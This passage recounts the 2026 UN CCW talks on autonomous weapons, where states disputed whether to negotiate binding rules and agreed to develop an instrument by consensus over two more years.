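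The expert group finished its last session in the early hours of 5 September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), called "significantly watered down", although a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. The decision was left to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva that November. By the middle of the week, the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding agreement, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and Løvold reports that the majority gave up one phrase after another to try to satisfy Russia and the United States. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether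 it would be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said the work should establish which weapons the law can forbid and which it can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Fihn, Gandenberger's former colleague and now the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".
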